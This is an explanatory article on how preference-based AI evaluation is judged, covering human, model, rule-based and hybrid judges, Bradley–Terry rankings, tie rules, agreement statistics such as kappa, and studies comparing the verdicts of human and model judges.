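# Reporting the judge in preference-based AI evaluation: human, model, rule-based and hybrid judges and their prompts

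## What is preference-based evaluation, and who or what can judge it?

Preference-based evaluation measures AI systems by which of their answers a judge prefers. The judge sees two systems' answers to the same request and picks the better one. After many comparisons, evaluators can rank the systems by win rate, the share of a system's comparisons in which the judge preferred its answer. The judge may be a person, a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots), a fixed rule, or a combination of these.

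The older method marks answers against a key. It suits multiple-choice questions, which have one right letter, but nobody can write a key for a travel blog post about Hawaii. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) included that task in their question set for *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* and argued that a rule-based program can hardly assess such answers. The usual metrics of similarity to a reference text do no better, since two good blog posts may share few words. Zheng and colleagues also noticed that users strongly preferred chatbots trained on human feedback, while standard tests with answer keys barely distinguished those chatbots from the same models before that training.

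A comparison shows which answer won, but not whether either answer is good. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) adds that aggregated preferences tend to reward perceived helpfulness and only weakly constrain factual correctness, honesty and safety.

### One comparison, from question to ranking

The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in April 2023 and is now called Arena. A visitor types any question, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor votes for one, keeps chatting until a winner emerges, or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the reveal count towards the ranking. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the site asks for a choice instead of a mark out of ten because it is hard to hold thousands of strangers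 to the one grading scale that marks would require.

The votes fill a win matrix, a table of each model's win rate against every other model. Simply averaging a model's win rates, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) calls naive, would make a model look strong if it happened to meet weak opponents.

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead. Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. Each system gets one positive number, its strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of the two strengths:

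P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

Suppose a judge prefers A to B in 75 of 100 comparisons, and B to C in 75 of 100. Strengths of 9 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C fit both results. The formula then predicts that A beats C in 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%, of comparisons, even if nobody has compared A and C directly. No set of strengths fits real votes perfectly, so a program searches for the set that makes the observed votes most probable.

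Leaderboards usually publish the logarithm of the strength on the scale of the Elo system from chess. On this scale, a rating lead of d points means a win probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly account of the Arena rankings, listed the top two models at 1527 and 1520 points in late November 2026, which gives the leader a 51% chance of beating the runner-up. The model in 22nd place had 1488 points, so the leader should beat it in only about 56% of comparisons.

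Detecting gaps this small takes many votes. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model enters the list. A thousand direct votes between two equal models still leave a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. Arena therefore prints a rank spread beside each rank, showing the best and worst rank that the confidence intervals allow.

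The model also assumes that judges' preferences fit a single order, but votes can violate this assumption. If judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of strengths reproduces their preferences. Fang and colleagues treat this as a basic limit of giving each system one number, which forces a single order on the results whether or not the judges have one.

### Ties and single scores

A win rate is hard to interpret without a rule for ties. Suppose system A wins 45 of 100 comparisons, loses 25 and ties 30. If a tie counts as half a win, A's win rate is 60%. Dropping ties gives 64%, and counting only outright wins gives 45%. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) describes Arena's ranking as entering each tie as both a win and a loss, at half the weight of a decisive vote.

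The choice matters because people often vote for a draw. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that 30 to 40% of votes were draws in three sets of Arena data. Rating systems usually treat a draw as a sign that the two models are equally good, and move their scores closer together. When Tang and colleagues left draws out of the rating updates, the ratings predicted later votes slightly better, by a relative 1 to 3%. A draw is mostly evidence about the question, since draws were about 1.4 times as likely on the easiest questions and on the most objective ones, while the closeness of the two ratings made almost no difference.

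Model judges differ considerably in how often they declare a tie. When *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to judge Arena conversations, it declared a tie in only 4.25% of the single-turn ones. Ties can also result from how organisations query the judge. Many model judges favour the answer in a particular position, so Zheng and colleagues queried the judge twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and recorded a win only if the same answer won both times. They counted inconsistent verdicts as a tie.

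Pairwise comparison, the format described so far, requires many more comparisons as systems are added. Ten systems make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. The evaluating organisation can instead compare every system with a single baseline, or use single-answer scoring, in which the judge marks each answer on its own, say from 1 to 10, and the higher mark wins. Zheng and colleagues warn that single-answer scoring can miss subtle differences between two answers, and that absolute marks probably shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. In either format, the organisation can show the judge a reference solution, which helps most in mathematics.

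### Four kinds of judge

| Judge | Receives | Does | Returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | The question and the answers, often with guidelines | Reads and chooses | A vote, including "tie" where the form offers it |
| Model | A judge prompt: instructions, criteria, question, answers, output format | Generates text, or computes a score or probability | A verdict with or without an explanation, a mark, or a probability |
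| Rule-based | Each answer and a fixed check | Runs the check, such as an exact match, a word count or a unit test | Pass or fail, or a count |
| Hybrid | Whatever its parts need | Runs rules, models or people in a set order | One combined verdict |

These labels are broad. Human judges include both the 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, whom Zheng and colleagues recruited and the anonymous members of the public who vote on Arena. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, divides model judges into general models that work from a prompt, models trained further for judging, and groups of models that reach a verdict together. With the simplest prompt, a model only has to say which answer is better, while with another it writes its own answer first, then analyses both candidates and gives a verdict.

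Two other types of model judge write no text. One is the reward model, typically a language model modified to output a single number instead of text. Developers mostly use reward models to train other models. A reward model scores each answer separately, and the answer with the higher score wins. It is trained on human preferences, again using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the larger the difference between two scores, the more likely the higher-scoring answer is to be preferred.

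Typed decision models are newer. The company TypeSafe released Jev, the first commercial model to be called a typed decision model, on 15 September 2026. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) defines the class by its interface. The caller supplies a text, a question and a closed list of options, and the model returns only a probability for each option. In an example from *GLiDE* (2026), a customer's parcel has arrived damaged and the model has to choose the next step. It returns 0.64 for a refund, 0.21 for a replacement, 0.11 for escalation and 0.04 for a request for more information.

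In *GLiDE*, each option gets a one-letter code, and the prompt ends where a language model would write the letter of its answer. Getting the answer takes one pass through the network, whereas generating text takes a pass for every word or part of a word. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) lists three question types that happen to suit judging. "Choice" picks among options, such as answer A or answer B, "noul" gives the probability of a yes, and "score" gives the average level on an ordered scale. Unlike a reward model, a typed decision model can take both answers as input at once, and the caller supplies the question.

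The main attraction of typed decision models as judges is their low price. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran eight of them as pairwise judges and found them 37 times cheaper than language-model judges of 2026. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared the accuracy of Jev with that of language models that checked one criterion at a time, and found a significant difference in only 8 of 27 comparisons. Jev mostly led on yes-or-no criteria and trailed only on graded scales. Tang and Zheng, who reviewed 28 papers from the first nine days after Jev's release, found no sign that the new output format itself improves accuracy over reading label probabilities from an ordinary language model. This evidence is very recent, and most of it concerns one product.

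### One pair of answers, four verdicts

The following request, answers and verdicts are invented. A parent asks two systems: "In at most 30 words, explain to a seven-year-old why the sea is salty."

Answer A (28 words): "Rain washes tiny bits of salt out of rocks. Rivers carry the salt to the sea. The water dries up into the air, but the salt stays behind."

Answer B (39 words): "Imagine rocks as giant salt shakers! Rain tickles a little salt out of them, rivers carry it to the sea, and when the sun dries the water up, the salt stays behind. That is why the sea tastes salty!"

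- The human judge is the parent, who doesn't count words and votes for B because the child will like the salt shakers.
- The rule-based judge is a word counter. A passes, B fails, and A wins. The counter would have passed 28 words of nonsense too.
- The model judge has a prompt about accuracy and clarity and gets the pair twice, once in each order. Both times it picks the answer that comes first, and the swap rule turns this into a tie.
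- The hybrid judge runs the word counter and calls the model only if both answers pass or both fail. Here the counter settles the matter and A wins. Had B kept to 30 words, the hybrid would have returned the model's tie.

If a tie counts as half a win, system A's win rate on this item is 0%, 100%, 50% or 100%, depending on the judge. The parent's and word counter's verdicts differ because they rest on different definitions of the task. The parent treated the word limit as a suggestion, while the word counter checks only that limit. The model's tie reflects an inconsistency in its own judging, but in a table of results it looks the same as a considered opinion that the answers are equally good.

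### How far two judges agree

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. Its weakness is that two judges who hardly look at the answers can agree often, if both nearly always give the same verdict. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the raw agreement between two judges, and c is the agreement they would reach if each gave verdicts at random, at their own usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

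In this invented example, a person and a model judge each label 100 answers as acceptable or harmful:

| | Model: acceptable | Model: harmful | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person: acceptable | 94 | 2 | 96 |
| Person: harmful | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 97 | 3 | 100 |

The person and the model judge agree on 94 + 1 of the 100 answers, so p = 0.95. By chance they would both say "acceptable" in 0.96 × 0.97 of cases and both say "harmful" in 0.04 × 0.03, so c = 0.932. Kappa is (0.95 − 0.932) / (1 − 0.932), about 0.26. The low figure reflects a real disagreement, since the model judge caught only one of the four answers that the person called harmful.

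Tables like this occur in practice. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) sorted 7,763 failures of AI shopping recommendations by type, once for OpenAI's models and once for Anthropic's. The two sets of labels matched in 95.1% of cases, but one type made up about 96% of each set, and kappa was 0.29.

Researchers disagree about what to do with such a result. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its test sets are deliberately imbalanced, so kappa would be low however well the annotators agreed. It reports raw agreement and two alternative coefficients instead. One of them, PABAK, sets chance agreement at one half for two labels and would give 0.90 for the table above. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside the chance-corrected figures. The second approach seems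 better, and printing the full table is better still, since a PABAK of 0.90 doesn't show the three missed answers. Readers can also use the full table to calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the shares of truly good and truly bad answers that it labels correctly.

Agreement figures also depend on how ties are counted. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 model judges on MT-Bench, the question set of Zheng and colleagues, and reports that "85% agreement" there corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Correcting for chance can't explain the whole drop, because 85% agreement with two equally common verdicts gives a kappa of 0.70. The paper's raw figure excludes every comparison that people called a tie, but its kappa apparently includes them. Zheng and colleagues had reported GPT-4's agreement both ways, as 85% without ties and 66% with them.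 If chance agreement is one in three, 66% gives a kappa of 0.49, so the different treatment of ties probably explains much of the gap.

### How model judges became common

The idea of using a language model as a judge is about as old as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Wolfe's *Using LLMs for Evaluation* traces it to a long study of GPT-4's abilities that appeared within ten days of the release and gave the idea less than a page. In that study, GPT-4 preferred its own answers to the alternative in 88% of cases, while people preferred GPT-4's answers in 48%, though only people could declare a tie. Shortly afterwards, Vicuna's developers used GPT-4 to grade their chatbot on 80 questions and drew criticism for it.

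Zheng and colleagues, largely the same group, then made the method respectable. They collected about 3,000 expert votes and found that GPT-4 agreed with the experts in 85% of non-tied cases, while the experts agreed with one another in 81%. They named the approach "LLM-as-a-judge" and presented it as a scalable way to approximate human preferences. In AlpacaEval, also from 2023, a model judge compares a system with a baseline on 805 instructions in under three minutes and for less than $10.

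By July 2026, the method had appeared in guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. *Best Practice* describes automatic grading, often by a language model, as increasingly central to how organisations compare AI systems. It recommends that evaluators check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, and use the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every system.

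### What specifies a judge

"Graded by GPT-4" or "rated by humans" leaves most of the judge undescribed. A full specification has five parts:

- Identity and version. For people, this means who they are and how the organisation recruited them; for a model, the exact release. Among the Jev studies that Tang and Zheng reviewed, only two recorded the dated snapshot.
- Prompt. This is the full text that the judge receives, including the rubric, the layout of the answers and the required output format. For people it is the guidelines and the buttons on the form.
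- Policy. Where safety is at stake, the judge needs written rules on which content counts as harmful and which refusals count as correct.
- Settings. The main one for a language model is temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into its text. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated their own verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.
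- Aggregation. This covers the number of calls per pair, the order of the answers, the tie rule, the way several judges combine, and the step from verdicts to a win rate or a Bradley–Terry score. For a hybrid judge it includes the condition that sends a case from one part to the next.

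## How do results differ between human judges and model judges?

A model judge can agree much more closely with one group of people than with another. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared one model judge with two groups of people who had scored the same 1,600 news summaries on the same four qualities. Depending on the quality, the judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the average scores of three experts, but only at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks). A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

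Each crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. But their scores depended on the news article and hardly at all on which of the 16 systems had summarised it, which made them useless for ranking the systems. The experts' average predicted the crowd's scores no better than the model did. From the smallest to the largest of six model judges, the correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowd never passed 0.06. Narayanan doesn't identify the cause. Both groups had the same instructions, but the experts rated twice and saw one another's first scores before the second round.

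### What papers omit about their raters

In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) audited how researchers describe human evaluation. They began with 9,172 papers from the main language technology conferences between 2023 and 2025 and narrowed these to 1,891 that apparently used people to assess long generated texts. They then read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in full and checked each against 20 criteria.

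| Detail | Share of the 284 papers without it |
| --- | --- |
| Qualities that the raters assessed | 2% |
| Number of samples rated | 15% |
| Number of raters | 23% |
| Any background information about the raters | 29% |
| Instructions to the raters | 48% |
| Agreement between the raters | 54% |
| Recruitment platform | 65% |
| Method for resolving disagreement | 70% |
| Pay | 71% |
| Conditions for taking part | 86% |
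| Standard errors or confidence intervals | 90% |

Some criteria don't apply to every study. For example, raters who discuss each item until they agree have no agreement figure to report. Mei and colleagues still expect most studies to meet 15 or 16 of the 20 criteria, but the median paper met seven. The audit was lenient, because a paper got credit for giving any information at all. It also relied on human judgement, and in a trial on five papers, the coders' answers to yes-or-no questions matched the lead authors' with a kappa of only 0.51. The percentages are therefore approximate, but the gaps are too wide for coding errors to explain.

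Among papers that gave the number of raters, three was the most common number, followed by two. Among those that described the raters, half recruited experts, 31% recruited students, and 13% used the paper's own authors, who have an interest in the result. Among those that explained how they settled disagreements, 38% used a majority vote and 24% used an average.

These gaps also affect model judges, because researchers check model judges against human ratings. At EMNLP, one of the conferences, people and models assessed the same qualities in 4% of the relevant papers in 2023, 30% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting among the papers that used people to check model judges.

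### Arena votes judged again by five models

In the most direct recent comparison, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models judge 4,000 pairs of answers from nine systems. An Arena visitor had already voted on each pair, and each model saw every pair in both orders. One of their preregistered hypotheses was that the models would often disagree with individual votes but still rank the systems much as people did.

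They measured the similarity of rankings with Kendall's tau. This is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Nine systems make 36 pairs, so each tau value corresponds to a specific number of reversed pairs.

| Judge | Kappa with the votes | Kendall's tau with the human ranking | Reversed pairs, of 36 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
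| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

The median tau with the human ranking was 0.67, below the 0.8 that the hypothesis required. Two cheap judges came close to the human ranking, two larger models from Anthropic did worse, and GPT-6 Luna's ranking correlated only weakly with it. Han and Kim point out that this comparison measures how closely a judge matches the preferences of Arena's voters, not whether the judge is right.

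The kappas somewhat understate the judges' performance. Han and Kim kept only votes that named a winner, but the judges' two verdicts resolved to a tie in 12 to 22% of cases, and each tie counts as a disagreement. If the votes were split about evenly between left and right, the kappas imply that, in cases where the judge picked a winner, Flash-Lite agreed with the voter roughly 70% of the time and Luna 54%, barely better than chance.

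Some of the remaining disagreement probably comes from the voters. When the smallest judge from each of the three providers picked a winner, all three opposed the voter in 15.8% of cases, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. The models may share a bias, or the voter may have made a choice that few other people would make. Each pair of answers had only one human vote, which isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. But the three judges reached the same wrong conclusion on only one of the 23 pairs of systems with a clear human winner, which suggests that much of the noise averages out. Han and Kim also cite an analysis by Arena's own team, in which voters agreed with twelve models only 60.6% of the time when the models were unanimous.

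### Three examiners and 26 models on the same exam answers

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether expert raters with a written standard provide a more stable basis for comparison, using the Thai bar examination. Three trained examiners and 26 language models gave the same 15 essay answers marks out of 10. All of them had the question, the official grading regulation, a reference answer and the candidate's essay.

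On 12 of the 15 answers, the examiners agreed with one another nearly as well as three leading models did. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that handles several raters and graded marks, was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models. In the other three answers, the candidate reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides the case. The regulation awards 0 to 1 for a right conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning, but has no rule for this omission.

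| Contested answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

These three answers lower the examiners' alpha for the whole set to 0.36, compared with 0.77 for the three models. With so few answers, the 95% intervals are wide, from −0.09 to 0.71 for the examiners and from 0.54 to 0.91 for the models.

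Of the 26 models, 22 gave the contested answers an average of at least 5, in or near the range of examiners B and C. Three had averages between the two readings. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, with an average of 2.33, came near examiner A, and no model consistently marked as A did. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that the models adopted the majority reading. The marks seem to support a slightly weaker claim, because the three leading models called the reasoning in the first contested answer acceptable, while B and C called it good and A called it unusable.

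How closely a model judge appears to match human examiners depends on how the evaluating organisation resolves disagreement between them. For the first answer, a model's mark of 5.5 looks almost perfect against the examiners' average of 5.3 but harsh against their median of 7. If the organisation then picks the judge that best matches the panel, it will tend to pick one that never marks like examiner A, and readers won't be able to tell from the final agreement figure that A read the answer differently. For a candidate, the choice of examiner made a difference of between four and seven marks on a three-question paper with a usual pass mark of 15 out of 30.

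The study can't show how common such splits are, because its evidence is three answers to one question and one dissenting examiner. The researchers also deliberately skipped the usual session in which examiners compare their marking beforehand. That session might have removed the split, or at least led someone to write the missing rule.

### A majority vote of eight models

One possible remedy for an unreliable model judge is to ask several. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried this on a question of taste, namely where to place an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. For each of 258 conversations, the paper compared versions of the answer with the same advertisement at the front, early, late or at the end. People compared two versions at a time on six questions, including which they preferred overall, once with the advertisement marked as sponsored and once without the label.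 Eight leading models answered the same questions, and both people and models could choose A, B or a tie.

Individual models matched the human label in 44 to 50% of cases, where random guessing would match it in 33%. The majority vote of all eight models matched it in 47.9% of cases with the sponsorship label and 50.4% without, about the same as the best single model. Voting cancels out mistakes that judges make independently, so either these models make many of the same mistakes or much of the mismatch comes from noise in the human labels. Voting also failed to beat the best single judge in Han and Kim's panel, where the majority vote of five judges reached a tau of 0.78, below the two best members.

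Human and model judges also differed on the best place for an unlabelled advertisement. People preferred it late within the answer, whereas seven of the eight models ranked the end as the best place. When the advertisement was labelled, people and those seven models both favoured the end. A company that relied on the models would therefore put unlabelled advertisements in a different place than its users would choose.

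It is hard to know how well a perfect judge could have done, because nobody can calculate how often two people would have given the same answer. The dataset has 18,576 human judgements, which is exactly 258 conversations times six pairs of placements, two labelling conditions and six questions. Each question about each pair therefore has only one human label per condition. It is also unclear who the raters were, because one appendix gives the number of recruits as 12 students and researchers, while a later table lists 32 raters in one condition and 30 in the other.

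The human preferences are stable in aggregate, however. Ai and colleagues repeatedly split the conversations in half and estimated the preferred placements from each half, and the reliability of the overall preference was about 0.97. They also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on some of the labels. It matched 50.5% and 55.8% of the labels left out of its training, more than any of the eight larger models, so the human choices contain a pattern that those models did not capture.

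### Why close systems change places

Model judges agree with people more often when one answer is much better than the other. *ReFigBench* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this using AI agents' attempts to rebuild 1,000 scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides. GPT-5.4 scored each slide out of 100 with a rubric, and people compared pairs of slides without knowing which agent had made them. The table covers the 2,990 comparisons in which the person picked a winner.

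| Gap between the judge's two marks | Comparisons | Judge agrees with the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 2 points | 306 | 47% |
| 2 to under 5 | 610 | 58% |
| 5 to under 10 | 816 | 70% |
| 10 or more | 1,258 | 87% |

Two people agreed with each other 59% of the time. The model judge's figures exclude the 30% of human verdicts that were ties, so the comparison is fair only if the 59% also excludes ties. An overall agreement rate depends heavily on how many easy pairs the test contains, so an organisation can raise it by adding a few very weak systems.

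Across the ten agent set-ups, the model judge's average scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the human ratings. But in two of the five cases where the same model was tested with two different methods, people and the judge ranked the methods in opposite orders. For Claude Opus 4.6, the judge scored a direct method three points higher than a specialised one, but people preferred the specialised one. Fan and colleagues attribute this to different criteria, since the rubric gives 25 points for keeping slides editable, while people mostly rewarded how the slides looked.

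A judge can change a ranking by disagreeing with people on only a few verdicts. In an invented example, people compare three systems, 100 times per pair. A and B are close, and C is weak. Judge 1 matches every human verdict except five, where it gives A's win to B. Judge 2 gets 40 of the verdicts on A and B wrong, 20 in each direction, so their win totals stay the same.

| | People | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
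| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A beats B | 52 of 100 | 47 of 100 | 52 of 100 |
| A beats C | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| B beats C | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Verdicts that match people's | | 295 of 300 | 260 of 300 |
| Leader | A | B | A |

Judge 1 ranks the wrong system first despite agreeing with people 98% of the time, while Judge 2 agrees only 87% of the time but gets the ranking right because its errors cancel out. With 100 comparisons, the human lead of 52 to 48 could be due to chance. With 10,000 comparisons and the same percentages, the lead would be real, but Judge 1's wrong ranking would also look very certain.

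An average can hide one-sided errors of this kind. In *PsychAgent* (2026), Gemini 3's ratings of AI counsellors differed from one human rater's by only −0.022 on average, but by −0.170 for one system, TheraMind. The ranking stayed the same, but it might have changed if another system had scored close to TheraMind.

### Can a model imitate one particular rater?

Most model judges are meant to match a typical human verdict. A model that could imitate individual raters might preserve minority views that are lost when a panel's verdicts are averaged. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 4,200 judgements from 32 trained raters, who compared pairs of answers for helpfulness or harmlessness and could also choose "neutral". They then gave a model one to eight of a rater's earlier judgements and had it predict that rater's verdicts on 60 other pairs. In some set-ups, they also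 gave it the rater's own explanations, recorded while the rater watched a replay of the task.

The explanations improved the predictions most. With eight examples and explanations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 48.2 to 58.1% on harmlessness and from 50.0 to 55.8% on helpfulness. Averaged over all set-ups, the gains were only 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness. Records of what raters clicked and how long they looked at it often made the predictions worse.

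The models were not significantly more accurate than a much simpler method that always guesses the rater's most frequent verdict. On the pairs where a rater departed from the majority, about a fifth of the total, the models matched the rater in 36 to 37% of cases, compared with 33% for random guessing among three options. He and colleagues fairly describe the individual signal as genuine but modest.

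So a model given a few examples can't yet replace a dissenter like examiner A. The models in this test date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Nobody asked the raters to judge any pair twice, so it is also unknown how often they would have repeated their verdicts.

### Are human labels the reference?

On one view, human labels are the reference that a model judge has to match. For claims about what people prefer, this is almost true by definition, because voters can't be wrong about what they preferred. Human ratings can also be more stable than a model's. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) added superficial markers, such as an appeal to authority, to answers without otherwise changing their text. The model judge's scores fell by 0.57 to 1.56 points, while the human ratings changed by less than 0.3.

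The opposing view is that human labels are too noisy and too easily swayed to serve as a standard. Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that their experts agreed with one another in only about 63% of cases when ties were counted, and *MindTailor* (2026) uses that figure as its benchmark. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the scores of 16 experts had an average correlation of only 0.158 with one another, while a model judge's scores had a correlation of 0.715 with the experts' combined score.

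That comparison favours the model, since averaging 16 people's judgments removes most of their individual noise. A fairer test compares one expert with the average of the other 15. If the experts are roughly alike, a correlation of 0.158 between individuals implies a correlation of about 0.34 in that test, which reduces the model's lead but doesn't eliminate it.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that separately analysing items on which people disagreed, as researchers often do, automatically lowers the figure for human agreement. Researchers then find that the model agrees with the pooled label better than people agree with one another, but even a human judge can appear to beat the panel on such items. The low alpha for the Thai examiners' contested question deserves some caution for the same reason.

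Noise shrinks as more people vote, but a shared bias doesn't. Several studies point to biases of this kind:

- Length. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. Some of this may reflect quality, since the lowest-rated models often gave very short answers, and adjusting the ratings for style weakened the link with length only slightly. *DSArena* (2026) found that people chose the data-science report with more pages in 68.9% of comparisons, against 57.6% for three model judges on the same pairs.
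- Presentation. Participants in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) rated comments by a person and by an AI as about equally accurate. Asked which annotator they preferred, 43.9% chose the AI and 23.4% the person, apparently because of its style and structure.
- Expectations. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' ratings of a model followed what they expected from it more than how it performed.
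- Deference. When experts in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reviewed their disagreements with a model and could read its reasons, they gave way more often on topics further from their own expertise.
- Attitudes to AI. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people with a more negative view of AI corrected its suggested labels more often. They sometimes corrected labels that were right, but were more accurate overall.

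Judges can also disagree for principled reasons rather than because of noise or bias. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) argues that certified mental-health experts may judge the same chatbot reply differently because they follow different but coherent clinical philosophies. Averaging their scores produces a position none of them holds, much like the 5.3 for the Thai exam answer.

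The choice between the two positions depends on the claim. Votes from a product's likely users are the right reference for "users prefer A", whatever their reasons, but they are weak evidence for "A is more accurate". A model judge trained or selected to match those votes provides no better evidence of accuracy.

### What each position means for a report

An organisation that uses human labels as the reference should describe its raters as fully as it would a model judge, including their pay, how many rated each item and how it resolved disagreements. Mei and colleagues fit most of their study's essential details into one paragraph, which they offer as a minimum template. The report should give both human-human and human-judge agreement, measured on the same items with the same tie rule. Agreement figures for each system matter more than the overall average because they can reveal an error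 that favours one competitor. They are also the starting point for statistically correcting a win rate.

If the organisation regards human labels as noisy, it has reason to collect several per item and publish them individually. Readers can then treat the model as another rater and see whether its verdicts fall within the range of human opinion. The organisation should also report whether the raters knew which system had written each answer and whether they had seen an AI's verdict before judging. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, the raters who checked the model judge knew neither the source model nor the judge's scores. It also helps to report how often the longer answer won.

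Under either position, the headline result should name the judge so that readers can check the claim. For example, it should say "Arena voters preferred A to B in 52% of comparisons" rather than "A is better than B." If people and a model judge rank two closely matched systems differently, the report should print both rankings.

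## What do rule-based and hybrid judges change?

A rule-based judge always gives the same verdict on the same text, which people and language models often don't. Its mistakes are just as consistent, and they can hurt one system more than another. Hybrid judges can correct some of these mistakes, but they add choices that a report must disclose.

### How a rule reaches its verdict

*CAPITU* (2026), a test of instruction following in Brazilian Portuguese, includes requests that the answer begin with a particular word. A program can judge this in four steps:

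1. It extracts the part of the answer that matters, here the first word.
2. It normalises that part by removing differences that shouldn't count, such as capital letters.
3. It applies the check, here whether the result equals the required word.
4. It records a pass, a fail or, in some designs, no verdict.

In one case the required word was "Observando", but the program extracted "#" and recorded a fail. The "#" marks a heading in Markdown, a notation that chat programs turn into formatted text, so readers normally don't see it. If the heading began with "Observando", the answer did what the user had asked, and the error was in the first two steps.

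How a rule-based judge extracts the final answer can matter more than how it checks it. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) had the model Qwen3-8B solve 1,319 school mathematics problems and scored the saved answers with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in each answer gave a score of 90.4%, and taking the number after a "####" marker gave 87.9%. Searching for phrases such as "answer is" or a final equals sign gave only 54.6%, because this rule also picked up intermediate results. Answers that stop too early also fail. When Verma limited the same model to 8 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, it scored 0.08%, compared with 93.2% at a limit of 1,024.

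The last step needs a policy for answers that the program can't read. The rules in *AutoVerifier* (2026) abstain when the final answer is missing, when two final values conflict or when the unit is unfamiliar. An organisation that records these cases as fails can't tell wrong answers from unreadable ones.

Pass-or-fail verdicts also produce many ties. Suppose system A passes 90% of items and system B passes 88%, independently of each other. They tie on 80% of items, because both pass or both fail. A's win rate is then 51% if a tie counts as half a win, and 55% if the organisation drops ties.

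### Good answers rejected, bad answers accepted

Rules that compare an answer with a fixed form mostly err by being too strict. In *CAPITU*, a person judged 100 answers without seeing the program's verdicts and disagreed with the program on eight. The program had failed all eight, so it rejected 13% of the 61 answers that the person accepted. *CAPITU* concludes that its published scores are lower bounds. That is slightly too strong, because although the person upheld all 53 passes, a sample of that size can't rule out that about 5% of passes are wrong.

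The problem grows when correct answers can take many forms. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use to train language models. In one of these studies, rules recognised 86 to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35 to 58% in general science. In another, *TinyV* (2025), two language models re-examined about 226,000 answers that a rule had rejected and judged 38.5% of them correct. The usual causes of these errors were differences in language, formatting or notation.

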